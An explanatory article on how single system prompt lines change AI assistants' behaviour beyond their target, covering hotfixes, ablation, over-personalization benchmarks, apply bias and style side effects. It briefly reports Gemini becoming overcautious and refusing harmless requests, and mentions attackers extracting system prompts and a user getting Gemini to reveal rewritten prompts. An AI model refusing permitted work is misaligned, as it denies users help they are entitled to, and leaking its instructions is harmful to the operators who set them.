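# Unintended broad effects of single-line system prompt instructions

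## What a system prompt line does, and what counts as an unintended effect

A system prompt is text that a company places before the user's first message in every conversation with an AI assistant. It contains facts the model could not have learned in training, such as the names of the company's current products, and instructions on tone, length, formatting and refusals. A line is one of those instructions, usually a sentence or two. Companies often add, reword and delete lines, mostly to correct a specific behavior, but a line sometimes also changes the model's responses in unrelated conversations. Documented cases include an instruction about controversial claims given to Grok, xAI's chatbot, and a limit on the length of text written by Claude Code, a programming agent.

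Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes some of its system prompt text. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, Claude's web, desktop and mobile apps use a system prompt at the start of every conversation. The company updates it periodically, but the updates don't apply to products that outside developers build on Claude. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) runs to several thousand words. One line reads, in full, "Claude's outputs are reasonably concise." Another reads, "Claude avoids saying 'genuinely', 'honestly', or 'straightforward'."

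### How it differs from training and from a user's message

Training adjusts the numbers inside a model, called weights, over a vast number of examples, and the weights then stay fixed until the company trains the model again. A system prompt does not change the weights. The application sends it with each conversation, and the model produces its answer from the system prompt, the earlier messages and the latest question together. An edit to the system prompt therefore takes effect in the next conversation. Every line is also part of the input for every answer, including answers to questions the line's author never thought about.

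A user's message covers the request at hand and normally ranks below the system prompt. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) gives the example of a system prompt that rules out content about real public figures and a user who wants a homework essay on Taylor Swift. A model that gives the system prompt priority should refuse. The paper describes a stack of system prompt instructions, in which the company that trained the model sets baseline rules, application developers add their own within those limits, and users can store lasting preferences at the bottom. People writing at one level often cannot see what was written at the others.

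OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, calls its version of this ranking the chain of command. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI explains that each instruction has an authority level, which determines which one the model should follow when two conflict. But a model has to learn this ranking in training, so it strongly tends to obey a system prompt but isn't guaranteed to. OpenAI also lists among its known gaps that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

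### Why companies use lines as quick fixes

System prompt instructions are attractive because a company can add them quickly, without a new model. Anthropic published three versions of the Opus 5 prompt within four months, the first dated 24 July 2026. By 30 October it had added a paragraph on plain writing, a rule against quoting users' messages back to them and a section on doses of children's medicines. Ten days later it added instructions for helping people decide how to vote.

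Some fixes of this kind address serious problems. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it reported some regressions in how the models responded to users discussing suicide and self-harm, and largely addressed them by updating its chat app's system prompt.

Observers of system prompts call such lines hotfixes, a term from software. O'Reilly's *Unpacking Claude's System Prompt* defines them as short instructions against an undesired behaviour, added before a more robust fix is ready. It reports that all the hotfixes in the prompt for Claude 3.7 were gone from the prompt for Claude 4.0, but the newer model still did not fall for a trick question that one of them had targeted, probably because Anthropic had trained the correction into the model. In *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, Breunig (2026) writes that the ban on "honestly" seems to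 be a hotfix too. He guesses that the habit was hard to train out or was reported too late. He also notes that when some of these habits return in later models, the lines against them return too.

Neumann and colleagues see a risk in how easily anyone can write a system prompt line and deploy it. Prompting can become the default remedy even where another would be more reliable, and people who fix one problem this way are tempted to try it on the next.

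### What the research supports

*Prompt Governance?* is also the broadest survey of what people expect from system-level instructions, which include system prompts and other standing instructions. It searched for work from 2022 to 2025, narrowed 923 records to 287 papers, and extracted each paper's distinct claims about what such instructions achieve. It then sorted the claims into eight goals, marked each claim as supporting or doubting that instructions further the goal, and found both kinds of claim for every goal.

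| Goal | A supporting claim | A critical claim |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with stated values | Spelling out values reduces unsafe outputs | Models follow built-in values more reliably than user-defined ones |
| Accessibility | Developers can change behaviour at once by editing text | Readable text does not make behaviour predictable |
| Adaptability | One model can serve many domains and roles | Models lose track of instructions in long or conflicting contexts |
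| Performance | Well-designed instructions raise task accuracy | Some studies find no measurable effect |
| Stability | Explicit priorities keep behaviour consistent | More guidelines, or a new order, can make outputs less stable |
| Security | Defensive instructions block many malicious inputs | Attackers extract system prompts at high rates |
| Implementation | Repeated revision produces better prompts | Automatically written prompts may drift from the intended meaning |
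| Auditability | Documentation lets reviewers trace prompts | Effects vary with the model and with small changes of phrasing |

The review maps claims but does not pool measurements, so it provides no estimate of how often a given line has unintended effects or how large they are. Many of the contradictions may be only apparent, since papers that disagree usually tested different models on different tasks. Still, the entries on accessibility and stability apply directly to single lines. If order and phrasing change what an instruction does, reading it carefully is no substitute for measuring its effect on a particular product.

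Governments have partly assumed that the text of a system prompt shows how a model will behave. Neumann and colleagues examine a US executive order of July 2025 that lets companies selling language models to federal agencies disclose their system prompts as evidence of political neutrality. The December guidance implementing the order doesn't mention system prompts in its section on model evaluations. The EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models is better in one respect, because evaluators receive the prompt along with the model's specification, but it doesn't call for new tests when a company edits the prompt. Neumann and colleagues warn of a "false sense of control", a risk that would apply to product teams as well as regulators.

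### Defining a side effect by comparison

Every line has target conversations, which are the ones its author meant to change, and all others are off-target. Sometimes the wording marks the boundary. Anthropic opened its section on children's medicines by restricting it to cases where someone who is not a healthcare professional asking for work explicitly says that the medicine is for a child. The line on concise outputs was presumably meant for some set of long-winded answers, but its wording applies to everything from a greeting to a tax question.

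A side effect is a measurable change in behaviour that the author did not intend, whether in off-target conversations or in another trait of the answers. Finding one takes a comparison. The same model answers the same conversations twice, once with the line and once without it, while the rest of the prompt stays as it was. Since a model can answer the same question differently on each run, the tester needs repeated runs or a large sample. The effect on any behaviour is then a difference between two rates:

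effect = (rate with the line) − (rate without the line)

The tester calculates this separately for target and off-target conversations, because improvements in one and harm in the other could cancel out in a single average over all traffic. In the target conversations, the tester also has to score more than the fault the line is meant to fix, because an answer can lose that fault and get worse in some other way.

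Ablation means removing one line from a working prompt and rerunning the same tests. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes the company using ablation to learn the impact of each line. The tests normally come from an evaluation suite, the fixed set that a company runs on an assistant before releasing a change.

*Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (2026) uses neutral answers as its baseline and compares them with answers written under a style instruction. A second model judges which answer in each pair shows more of some other quality, giving a win rate between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means no difference. The paper also defines "side effect" more narrowly, counting a change only if it runs against what the similarity of the two qualities would suggest. An increase in a quality closely similar to the requested one therefore doesn't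 count. The wider definition is more useful for a company changing a live product, since a predictable but unwanted change still reaches users.

The comparison can also reveal changes that nobody thought to test for. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) compares answers from before and after an intervention and describes the differences in ordinary language. In one case, the hypothesized differences included wrong dates, blanks left in answers and drift towards unrelated subjects such as K-pop.

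Without comparing outputs with and without a line, it is easy to blame the wrong cause. Breunig finds the prose of Fable 5 and Opus 5 dense and clipped, as if the models were writing bulleted lists with the bullets removed, and he attributes this partly to a line that discouraged bullets without giving a reason. His explanation is plausible, since the prompt in Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026) strictly forbids bullets and numbered lists in reports and explanations unless the person asks for a list or ranking. Anthropic loosened this rule in *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) and gave a reason for avoiding formatting in personal chats. But the Opus 5 prompt had the looser wording from its first published version in July, and Breunig makes the same complaint about that model. Either the strict line explains less than he thinks, or it affected Opus 5 through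 a version of the prompt that Anthropic did not publish. Running Fable 5 with and without the line would largely settle the question.

### A hypothetical example with traffic

The number of conversations a line was not meant to change matters more than prompt writers tend to expect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant handles 1,000,000 conversations a day and 1 percent of them, 10,000, show some fault. A new line fixes 80 percent of those, or 8,000, but also alters 2 percent of the other 990,000, or 19,800.

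- Target conversations cured: 8,000
- Off-target conversations altered: 19,800

The line changes almost two and a half times as many conversations outside its target as it fixes inside it, even though its author would see it fix 80 percent of the targeted conversations and change only 2 percent of the others.

The general condition is short. Let *p* be the share of conversations with the fault, *c* the share of those that the line cures, and *r* the share of all other conversations that it alters. Altered off-target conversations outnumber cured ones whenever

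*r* > *cp* / (1 − *p*)

With the numbers above, the threshold is about 0.8 percent. If the fault appeared in 10 percent of conversations, the line could alter almost 9 percent of the rest before unintended changes outnumbered fixes. The risk is therefore greater for lines that target rare faults, as hotfixes often do.

An altered answer can be as good as the original or better. If one in ten of the 19,800 got worse, the line would make 1,980 conversations worse and fix 8,000, and most companies would keep it. If half got worse, it would make 9,900 conversations worse, which is more than it fixed. Severity can matter more than these totals, because a stilted phrase and a missing drug warning each count as one conversation.

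### Three routes to a side effect

Lines go wrong in three main ways: wrong scope, linked traits and interaction with other lines.

Wrong scope, or overgeneralization, means that the model applies a line to cases its author did not have in mind. Anthropic wrote its ban on "honestly" to stop Claude from sounding insincere when it speaks for itself. Claude would overgeneralize the ban if it also removed the word from dialogue that a novelist requested for a character who says it in every other sentence.

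With linked traits, the model may apply the line exactly where the author wanted and still change something else about the answer. For example, a request for concise answers could also make the model include fewer caveats or skip a step in a calculation. A side trait is a quality that changes in this way although the line did not mention it. Breunig's complaint about bullets would be an example if a test confirmed it, since the author asked for a different layout and the prose changed too.

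An interaction is an effect of two lines together that differs from the sum of their separate effects. If one line shortens the average answer by 20 words and another by 30 when each is tested alone, but the two together shorten it by 90, the interaction accounts for the 40 words beyond the expected 50. In the Opus 5 prompt, the line on concise outputs could interact with an instruction to keep responses "focused, brief, and concise", a preference for short sentences, and advice that shorter replies are safer when a conversation feels risky. Nobody can tell from the wording whether these lines overlap harmlessly or strengthen one another's effects more than Anthropic intended.

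Interactions between instructions are even harder for outsiders to study because they rarely have the whole prompt. Anthropic publishes one version of its core prompt for current models, used in some chats with web search turned off. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) asked Fable 5.1 about a tool missing from the published prompt. The model described rules for the tool and attributed them to further blocks of instructions covering memory, search and other features. This is the model's own account, but it is consistent with Anthropic's statement that other versions exist. An outside researcher who removes a line from the published prompt is therefore testing it alongside different instructions from those that surround it in the product.

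## Why an instruction is applied to conversations it was not meant for

Suppose a company runs a cooking assistant whose dinner recipes nearly all contain meat, and someone adds the line "Offer a vegetarian alternative" to its system prompt. The author was thinking only of dinner recipes, so the line does not mention them, and nothing else in the prompt excludes other questions. When a user asks how long raw chicken keeps in the fridge, the model has to infer from the line and the question alone whether the line applies. If it recommends tofu, it has overgeneralized the line.

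A model has to judge whether the line applies in every conversation, but it rarely does this as a separate step before writing an answer that follows the line or doesn't. A misplaced tofu recommendation could therefore come from a model that cannot tell when the line is relevant, or from one that can tell and follows the line anyway. Clearer wording should help in the first case but may help less in the second.

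Most of the evidence on this point comes from a related problem with assistants' memory features. Many assistants store facts about the user, such as a liking for jokes, and place them before each new conversation. Like a system prompt line, a stored preference is present whatever the user asks, and it seldom includes limits on when it applies. Researchers call it over-personalization when an assistant applies a preference where it doesn't belong.

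### Preferences that turn up in the wrong place

*BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong et al., 2026) asked ten models to write formal messages on behalf of ten invented users. Each user had about 152 stored attributes, five of which were preferences, such as a humorous tone, emoji or a nickname. The 39 situations included settling a tax discrepancy with an official and applying to a bank for a loan. Three annotators judged whether each preference belonged in each message, and the benchmark kept only the cases on which all three agreed. Another model checked which preferences appeared in the messages.

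The table below shows the results for the four largest models. "Misapplied" is the share of unsuitable preferences that a model used, and "rightly applied" is the share of suitable ones that it used. The last two columns give the same rates after the researchers told the model to include suitable preferences and leave out the others.

| Model | Misapplied | Rightly applied | Misapplied, told to select | Rightly applied, told to select |
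|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.48% | 88.69% | 12.80% | 84.87% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.15% | 87.63% | 40.68% | 84.84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.99% | 87.93% | 14.04% | 84.75% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40.95% | 87.33% | 21.52% | 86.55% |

Without the extra instruction, Gemini 3 Pro used unsuitable preferences almost as often as suitable ones. One loan application in the benchmark addressed the bank's officer as "Financial Wizard", and a document for a lawyer was written as a school newsletter. All ten models could list the stored preferences perfectly when asked, so the problem was not forgetting.

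Yoon and colleagues conclude that models treat preferences as "globally enforceable rules" and apply all of them more or all of them less. The results for Mistral 7B fit this conclusion, since it misapplied the fewest preferences of any model (38.49 percent) but also used only half of the suitable ones. The results for the four large models fit less well. These models used suitable preferences at nearly the same rate, but their misapplication rates differed by more than 45 percentage points, so GPT-5.2 was clearly choosing among preferences to some degree.

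Models do worse on everyday requests. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for something to fall asleep to. People recognized when a preference was irrelevant to the request 86 percent of the time. Four models did so between 6 and 38 percent of the time, although the prompt explicitly told them to judge whether the preference applied. The paper also reports that more capable models do worse, but the evidence is weak because it comes from only four models, and the smallest, Qwen2.5-7B, had the lowest score in the simplest version of the test.

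Telling a model to be selective helped in one benchmark and hurt in the other. In BenchPreS, the instruction removed most of Gemini 3 Pro's errors with little downside. When Feng and colleagues tried a similar reminder on failures from a commercial assistant, the share of preferences handled correctly fell from 54.8 to 24.1 percent. The results probably differ because the tasks do. A model writing a letter to a tax office can fall back on settled conventions, but a model asked for a gift idea can much more easily imagine that a preference is relevant. Many system prompt lines apply to open-ended conversations like the gift request.

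*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of adding memory to a model, using 1,700 test cases that cover irrelevant personal references, repetition and sycophancy. Adding memory lowered scores by 26.2 to 61.1 percent. On questions unrelated to the user's profile, GPT-4o-mini scored 99.94 out of 100 without memory and between 37.97 and 77.61 with it, depending on the memory system. Scores fell partly because the memory systems fetched stored entries even for unrelated questions, and a system prompt has no such fetching step to improve.

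The decline may not occur in every model. Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) suggest in *PersonaMem-v3* that models may incur an "over-personalization tax" as they get better at using what they know about a user, but in their tests the effects of memory modules varied between models and were sometimes opposite.

All these scores depend partly on models acting as judges. *PERSEVALBENCH* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such judges can recognize proper and improper uses of a user's history. One judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, caught 65.6 percent of the over-personalized answers and wrongly objected to 10.9 percent of the good ones. Such errors are a bigger concern for OP-Bench, whose judge has to assess whether a personal reference was necessary, than for BenchPreS, where people had already decided what was suitable and the judge only had to detect whether a preference was visible. The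 BenchPreS judge agreed with human annotators on 88.67 percent of a sample of 300.

### Knowing, deciding and generating

*Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (Jang, Jun and Lee, 2026) divides a model's handling of a preference into three stages: knowing whether the preference applies, deciding whether to apply or suppress it, and generating an answer that matches the decision. Because a bad final answer doesn't show which stage failed, the researchers tested each stage. They used four open-weight models with 8 to 31 billion parameters and cases from BenchPreS and the benchmark by Feng and colleagues.

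In one test on the BenchPreS cases, Google's Gemma-4-31B read each request and the stored preferences, then labelled each preference "Apply" or "Suppress" without writing an answer. It correctly labelled 99 percent of the preferences that it should suppress. The same model was then asked to write the message. A judge scored how strongly the unsuitable preferences showed in each answer, from 1 for no trace to 10 for strong traces throughout, and the average was 9.44.

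These results are much better than those Feng and colleagues obtained when they asked models for a judgement. On that benchmark's cases with explicitly stated preferences, the four models in the newer study correctly suppressed 74 to 81 percent. The newer study used different models, two labels instead of three, and English translations of the cases. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap, so the ability to recognize an irrelevant instruction probably depends a good deal on how the question is asked.

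Jang and colleagues used linear probes to check whether the knowledge disappears once a model starts on an answer. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a fact from the numbers inside a model. The researchers trained probes while the models were labelling preferences, then applied them while the models were writing answers. In the middle and later layers, the probes still separated suitable from unsuitable preferences well, scoring roughly 0.8 to 1.0 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. This shows that the information was still present, but it doesn't establish that the models used it, and the probes' confidence did not consistently predict how the models behaved.

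The next experiment separated deciding from generating by having the model write its labels and then its answer in one reply. In eleven of the twelve combinations of model and test set, the model followed wrong labels more often than it ignored correct ones. The labels were also worse when the model had to write an answer too. For example, Ministral-3-8B suppressed 84 percent of the unsuitable BenchPreS preferences when it only had to label them, but 19 percent when it also had to write the message.

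Raising GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort from low to high did not fix this. Its BenchPreS leakage score stayed almost the same, at 8.04 and 8.06.

### Apply bias

A drop from 84 to 19 percent could mean that the model had become worse at telling the two kinds of preference apart. It could also mean that the model still told them apart but leaned towards "Apply" in all cases. Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate these possibilities in people, for example when a radiologist starts reporting more tumours. Jang and colleagues adapted it to language models, where the leaning can be read directly from the probabilities. For each preference they calculated a decision score:

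*s* = log *p*(Apply) − log *p*(Suppress)

Here *p*(Apply) is the probability that the model assigns to the label "Apply". A score of zero means the two labels are equally likely, a positive score means the model is more likely to label the preference as one to apply, and a negative score means it is more likely to label it as one to suppress.

They compared the score under three prompts. One asked only for labels. Another asked for labels and then the fixed sentence "Task completed." The last asked for labels and then a real answer to the user. They read the score at the point of labelling, before the model had written any of the answer, so the prompts differed only in what the model expected to do next. To measure the shift between two prompts, they averaged the change for both kinds of preference:

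bias shift = ½ × [(change in mean *s* for suitable preferences) + (change in mean *s* for unsuitable preferences)]

Just having an answer to write raised the score in all twelve combinations, by 0.300 to 5.165. Having a fixed sentence to write instead had little effect in most cases and noticeably lowered the score in Gemma-4-31B, so the increase did not come from having a second task.

The model could still tell suitable preferences from unsuitable ones. The researchers measured this ability as the chance that a randomly chosen suitable preference scores higher than a randomly chosen unsuitable one. The change in this measure stayed within the margin they had set for noise in eleven combinations and barely exceeded it in the twelfth. Apply bias is this tendency to treat a preference as relevant despite still being able to tell relevant from irrelevant cases.

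A worked example shows how both can be true. Take a preference for emoji and a letter to a court, and suppose that the model gives the emoji a score of −1.5 when it only has to label them. That corresponds to an 18 percent probability of "Apply", so the model suppresses them. Ministral-3-14B's average shift on BenchPreS was about +2.4. Adding it gives

−1.5 + 2.4 = +0.9

The probability of "Apply" is now 71 percent, so the model puts the emoji in the letter. If the preference had started at −4, it would have ended at −1.6, and the model would still have left the emoji out. The two preferences keep the same order and distance from each other, but the cut-off at zero now falls in the wrong place. Apply bias therefore does the most damage in borderline cases, which for a system prompt line would be conversations that resemble the target without belonging to it.

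Some of the shift depended on the prompt's wording. The prompt for an answer also included an instruction to use the preferences the model had marked as relevant. When the researchers removed that instruction and asked only for an answer consistent with the labels, Ministral-3-14B's shift on BenchPreS fell from 2.441 to 1.618. Even with the new wording, the share of unsuitable preferences that the model labelled "Apply" rose from 20.8 to 45.4 percent when it had to give an answer.

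This argument has a gap, because researchers can observe a decision only by asking the model for one, and an ordinary assistant writes its answer without listing any labels. On BenchPreS, making Gemma-4-31B write labels before its answer cut its leakage score from 9.44 to 1.83, so the procedure meant to explain its ordinary failures removed most of them. Some leakage may come from a simpler process, in which words already in the prompt become more likely in the answer. Feng and colleagues found signs of this when a user asked for a gift for a cat, and stored words such as "lively" became more probable and pulled the answer towards a party. Hu and colleagues likewise found that models gave stored memories more than twice as much attention as the user's question, after adjusting for length. This process and apply bias could easily operate together.

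### Subtracting the bias or deciding separately

If a constant shift causes the errors, subtracting it should correct them. Jang and colleagues set aside a fifth of the cases to estimate the average shift for each model and test set, then subtracted it from every decision score before the model chose its label. With this correction, Ministral-3-8B's rate of correct suppression on BenchPreS rose from 15 to 71 percent.

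The gains were smaller on the everyday requests with explicit preferences, where its leakage score fell only from 5.37 to 4.94 and Gemma-4-31B's stayed at 4.68. The correction also made models drop some preferences they should have used, because a single average does not fit every case. If a suitable preference has a score of +1.0 and rises by only 0.8, subtracting the average of 2.4 leaves it at −0.6, and the model suppresses it.

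The other repair makes the decision in a separate call from the answer. The first call to the model produces the labels, and the second receives the labels and the request and writes the answer. The table compares leakage scores (lower is better) for an ordinary answer, for labels and answer in one call, and for separate calls.

| Model | Test cases | Ordinary answer | One call | Separate calls |
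|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B | Formal messages | 9.33 | 8.62 | 2.71 |
| Ministral-3-14B | Formal messages | 9.04 | 6.87 | 3.32 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Formal messages | 9.51 | 3.12 | 1.84 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Formal messages | 9.44 | 1.83 | 1.06 |
| Ministral-3-8B | Everyday requests | 8.05 | 5.14 | 4.47 |
| Ministral-3-14B | Everyday requests | 8.21 | 5.04 | 4.97 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Everyday requests | 8.87 | 5.59 | 4.83 |
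| Gemma-4-31B | Everyday requests | 8.30 | 4.89 | 5.23 |

Writing labels in a separate call worked very well for formal messages. For everyday requests, nearly all the improvement came from writing labels at all, and moving them to their own call added little. One would expect this if the models were worse at judging everyday requests, since a separate call can only pass on the model's judgement.

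Feng and colleagues went further and changed how the model judges this. Their method in effect checks whether a user who wanted the preference applied would have phrased the request this way. It fixed about 80 percent of the failures they had collected from the commercial assistant.

A company could adapt these repairs to system prompt lines. Subtracting the bias requires access to the model's probabilities while it writes, and a set of conversations labeled for whether the line should apply. To compile that set, the line's author would have to work out its limits, which may be as useful as the correction. Separate calls don't require access to the probabilities, but they add another model call before each answer. A simpler approach is to write the limits into the line itself, which is discussed in "Finding the responsible line and keeping an instruction within its scope".

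Apply bias in response to system prompt lines is still a conjecture. Jang and colleagues tested only stored preferences, though they expect similar shifts wherever a model must judge and generate in the same prompt. The effect may be larger for system prompts, because companies train models to obey them, and a line is usually a command, while a preference is a description. But that same training may include examples of when not to apply a line. It would be simple to repeat the experiment with system prompt lines instead of preferences.

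### How far an instruction can spread

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* did test instructions. The researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite one of 36 personas, such as a narcissist, a supporter of gun rights or somebody interested in maths, by placing a short text before every test prompt. The comparison model was identical but did not receive the text. The procedure ran as follows:

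1. Both models respond to the same statements, which fall into 36 groups, one for each persona. Every prompt asks whether the statement is something the model would say.
2. GPT-5 reads about 20 pairs of responses from one group and describes how the two models differ.
3. A cheaper model reads that description and a new response, without knowing which model wrote it, and scores from 0 to 100 how well the response matches the unmodified model.
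4. A statistical test keeps the description only if these scores separate the two models better than chance, with a correction for the number of descriptions under test.

For each persona, the other 35 groups are off-target contexts. The pipeline found a validated difference in 98.8 percent of them. In about 65 percent, the description identified the persona itself, according to a judge model. The judge model agreed with human raters about as often as the raters agreed with each other.

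In one example, the prompt was about the statement that same-gender attraction is natural. The unmodified model agreed, citing science, and added that as an AI it had no personal opinions. The model with a Hindu persona discussed the Vedas and righteous conduct.

The 65 percent is the more informative figure. Besides naming a persona, the added text told the model to speak as if the opinions were its own, while the unmodified model tended to point out that it was an AI. That contrast alone could produce a detectable difference in nearly any group, whatever the persona. Recovery ranged from 10 percent of off-target contexts for opposition to LGBTQ rights, which the model was apparently reluctant to express, to 88 percent for a desire to influence the world.

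The model was following its instruction, which set no limit on when to use the persona, so the researchers had in effect asked for a Hindu answer to a question about sexuality. The study therefore measures how far an instruction without limits spreads. It doesn't measure how often a model exceeds limits that the instruction's writer had in mind. Its prompts also invited opinions, which a persona can easily influence. The effect might be much smaller for a question about spreadsheet formulas.

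### Gemini's images of people

Overgeneralization has also caused public failures. One was Grok's off-topic replies in May 2025 (see "Telling an assistant not to avoid controversial claims"). Google had a comparable problem in February 2024, when it stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating images of people three weeks after launching the feature. Users had shown it generating images of racially diverse German soldiers of the Second World War, as Baum and Villasenor (2024) recount in *Rendering misrepresentation*.

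Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google wanted people who asked for football players, or for a person walking a dog, to see a range of people, but he wrote that its tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Separately, he wrote, the model had become much more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests.

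There is some evidence that a line in a prompt caused the problem with Gemini's images. Tom's Guide's *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* reports that Gemini rewrote each image request and passed it to a separate image generator, Imagen 2. It adds that Gemini's core instructions probably worked as a diversity filter, although Google had not confirmed this. Maginative's *Why Google is Pausing Gemini's Ability to Generate Images* reports that Peter Gostev, an AI expert, got Gemini to reveal the rewritten prompts and found that they explicitly added different ethnicities.

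Raghavan writes only of "tuning", which could mean training, instructions or both. Gemini probably added the ethnicities when it rewrote requests. An instruction may plausibly have made it do so, but no prompt published by Google confirms this, and nothing links an instruction to the refusals. The case is therefore weak evidence about what a single line can do, though it is good evidence that a reasonable aim can affect requests that the people who set it forgot to consider.

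A competing product shows how such a rule can apply both too broadly and too narrowly. OpenAI announced in 2022, in a passage that Maginative quotes, that its image generator DALL·E would diversify people when a request did not specify race or gender, as with "firefighter". That condition is explicit, but it also covers a request for a German soldier in 1943, which leaves race unstated even though the historical setting implies it. When Baum and Villasenor tested DALL·E in 2024, it expanded "a group of rich people" into a description of "a diverse group" but did not mention diversity when it expanded "rich people". The two requests mean almost the same thing, and DALL·E apparently treated them differently because one contained the words "a group of".

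## Why asking for one trait changes others

A system prompt line can change traits it doesn't mention, even in the conversations it was written for. In one example, a student remarks that the teacher should allow more time for an assignment. With no instruction on style, Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from Alibaba, agreed and mentioned thorough research and high standards. When told to be friendly, it began "I totally agree!", described everyone as rushing and stressed, and ended with another exclamation mark. A second model judged this answer friendlier but less professional.

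The example comes from *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*, which also offers an explanation. A model can only be friendly through its choice of words, punctuation and content, and readers judge other qualities by those same choices. An exclamation mark, for example, makes an answer both warmer and less formal. Putting the word "friendly" in a system prompt therefore brings in other writing habits too.

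### What comes with "friendly" and "expert"

The researchers compared 500 friendly answers from Gemma-4-E4B, a small Google model, with neutral answers to the same everyday remarks to see which features came with friendliness. The friendly answers used words such as "wonderful", "great" and "lovely" more often. They also added sympathy, good wishes, offers of further help and follow-up questions. In 62 percent of the pairs, only the friendly answer contained an exclamation mark.

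The judge found the neutral answer more professional in 87 percent of the pairs. Only the friendly answer had an exclamation mark in 66.9 percent of those pairs, compared with 29.2 percent of the rest. This is only a correlation, since an answer with exclamation marks is probably gushing in other ways too. Deleting the marks and judging the answers again would show how much the marks matter on their own.

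Telling the model to be expert added words such as "specific", "complex" and "robust", along with causal mechanisms, alternative approaches, edge cases and caveats. The judge rated the neutral answer more efficient in 66.4 percent of pairs. Because the researchers kept the answers at roughly the same length, the added detail presumably left less room for what the user needed first.

The effect was much weaker where the model had little room to elaborate. The neutral answer won on efficiency in 52 percent of text-processing tasks, such as translation and summarizing, and in 56 percent of questions about a given passage. It won 62 to 80 percent of the time in the other eight topics. The same line could therefore be a nuisance in an assistant that gives business advice but nearly harmless in a translation tool.

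### Thirteen traits in eight models

The main experiment covered many more traits. The researchers collected style words from the prompts in 125 papers on conversational agents and kept those that appeared in at least five. They dropped "concise", "detailed" and "short" to hold length constant. That left efficient, impartial, expert, helpful, outgoing, friendly, curious, polite, engaging, empathetic, professional, informative and caring. About half the agents in these papers had only one style word in their prompts, so the experiment resembles common practice, at least among researchers.

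For each of eight models, the procedure was as follows:

1. The model receives a system prompt that names the topic of conversation. In the styled version, the prompt also contains a sentence such as "Please be friendly in your response."
2. It answers 100 opening remarks from everyday conversations and 100 requests that people had sent to chatbots. It writes five styled answers to each.
3. Both versions of the prompt also give a target length, which is the average length of the model's own answers to that message without any style instruction.
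4. The judge, GPT-OSS-120B, reads a styled and a neutral answer in random order and picks the one that shows more of a given trait. It can't declare a tie.

The result is the styled answer's win rate, where 50 percent again means no difference. The 13 traits form 13 × 12 = 156 ordered pairs of a requested trait and another trait. The researchers calculated the win rate for all 156 pairs for each model in each kind of conversation, producing 16 tables.

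On average, the win rate for an unrequested trait was 16.6 points away from 50 percent. In 55.8 percent of pairs, the shift was at least 10 points and statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The average shift varied widely between tables, from 7.8 to 22.3 points, but side traits clearly moved in all of them.

Many of these shifts are unsurprising. Asking for one of the traits friendly, polite, engaging and empathetic tended to raise the others, and the same was true of expert, professional, informative and helpful. The conflicts were mostly between these two groups.

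Similarity in meaning between trait names predicts these effects only weakly. In a simple test, the researchers measured that similarity using another model's numerical representations of the words, and it explained 12.9 percent of the variance in win rates. A person who thinks about how a friendly answer reads might predict them better (see "Why authors and their tests miss the effects").

These results depend on a model's judgement. When GPT-5.5 rejudged the answers from five of the models, it agreed with the first judge on 76 percent of individual comparisons, but the win rates differed by only 3.4 points on average. The rates are therefore fairly robust to the choice of judge, though the researchers did not check them against human readers. A win rate also measures how consistently two sets of answers differ, but not by how much. If every friendly answer were very slightly less professional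 than its counterpart, a perfect judge would give the friendly answers a win rate of zero for professionalism.

A shift can be harmless. Someone asking a bank about a missed payment might want a professional tone, though someone chatting about an opera probably wouldn't.

### Friendly and professional, worked through

In everyday conversation, the judge found friendly answers from Llama-3.1-8B more professional than neutral ones in only 37.6 percent of 500 comparisons, or 188 times. The researchers ranked such results with a score that is high when the measured shift contradicts the similarity of the two words. For this pair it works as follows:

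1. The win rate is 12.4 points below 50 percent. Dividing by the typical spread of win rates in that table gives −0.789.
2. "Friendly" and "professional" are closer in meaning than the average pair of traits. On a comparable scale, their similarity is +1.467.
3. The signs differ, so the pair meets the paper's narrower definition of a side effect. The score is the gap between the two numbers, multiplied by the smaller of their sizes:

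score = |−0.789 − 1.467| × 0.789 ≈ 1.78

Multiplying by the smaller size gives pairs a low score when either number is close to zero. The score would have been zero if the signs had matched or the win rate had not differed significantly from 50 percent. The score is useful for choosing which of 156 pairs to examine first, but a company deciding whether to keep a line would care more about the 37.6 percent.

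Among requests for interpersonal traits, the drop in professionalism from asking for friendliness scored highest in everyday conversation for six of the eight models. The effect was strongest in Qwen3.5-27B. When the researchers tried new messages, its friendly answers were judged more professional only 9 percent of the time.

The effects also depend on which trait the line requests. In everyday conversation, asking for helpful answers made them more outgoing, but asking for outgoing answers made them less helpful. In task requests, "expert" made answers seem more curious, while "curious" made them seem less expert. One reason, the researchers hypothesize, is that a helpful answer often ends with an offer or a question, which comes across as sociable, whereas a model can be sociable without helping at all. A team that has tested how asking for one trait affects another still has to test the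 reverse.

### Asking for the lost trait back

The obvious fix is to name the lost trait as well, as in "Please be friendly but professional." The researchers tried this on the highest-scoring pair for each model and kind of conversation. If the original instruction had strengthened the other trait, they wrote "but not" instead.

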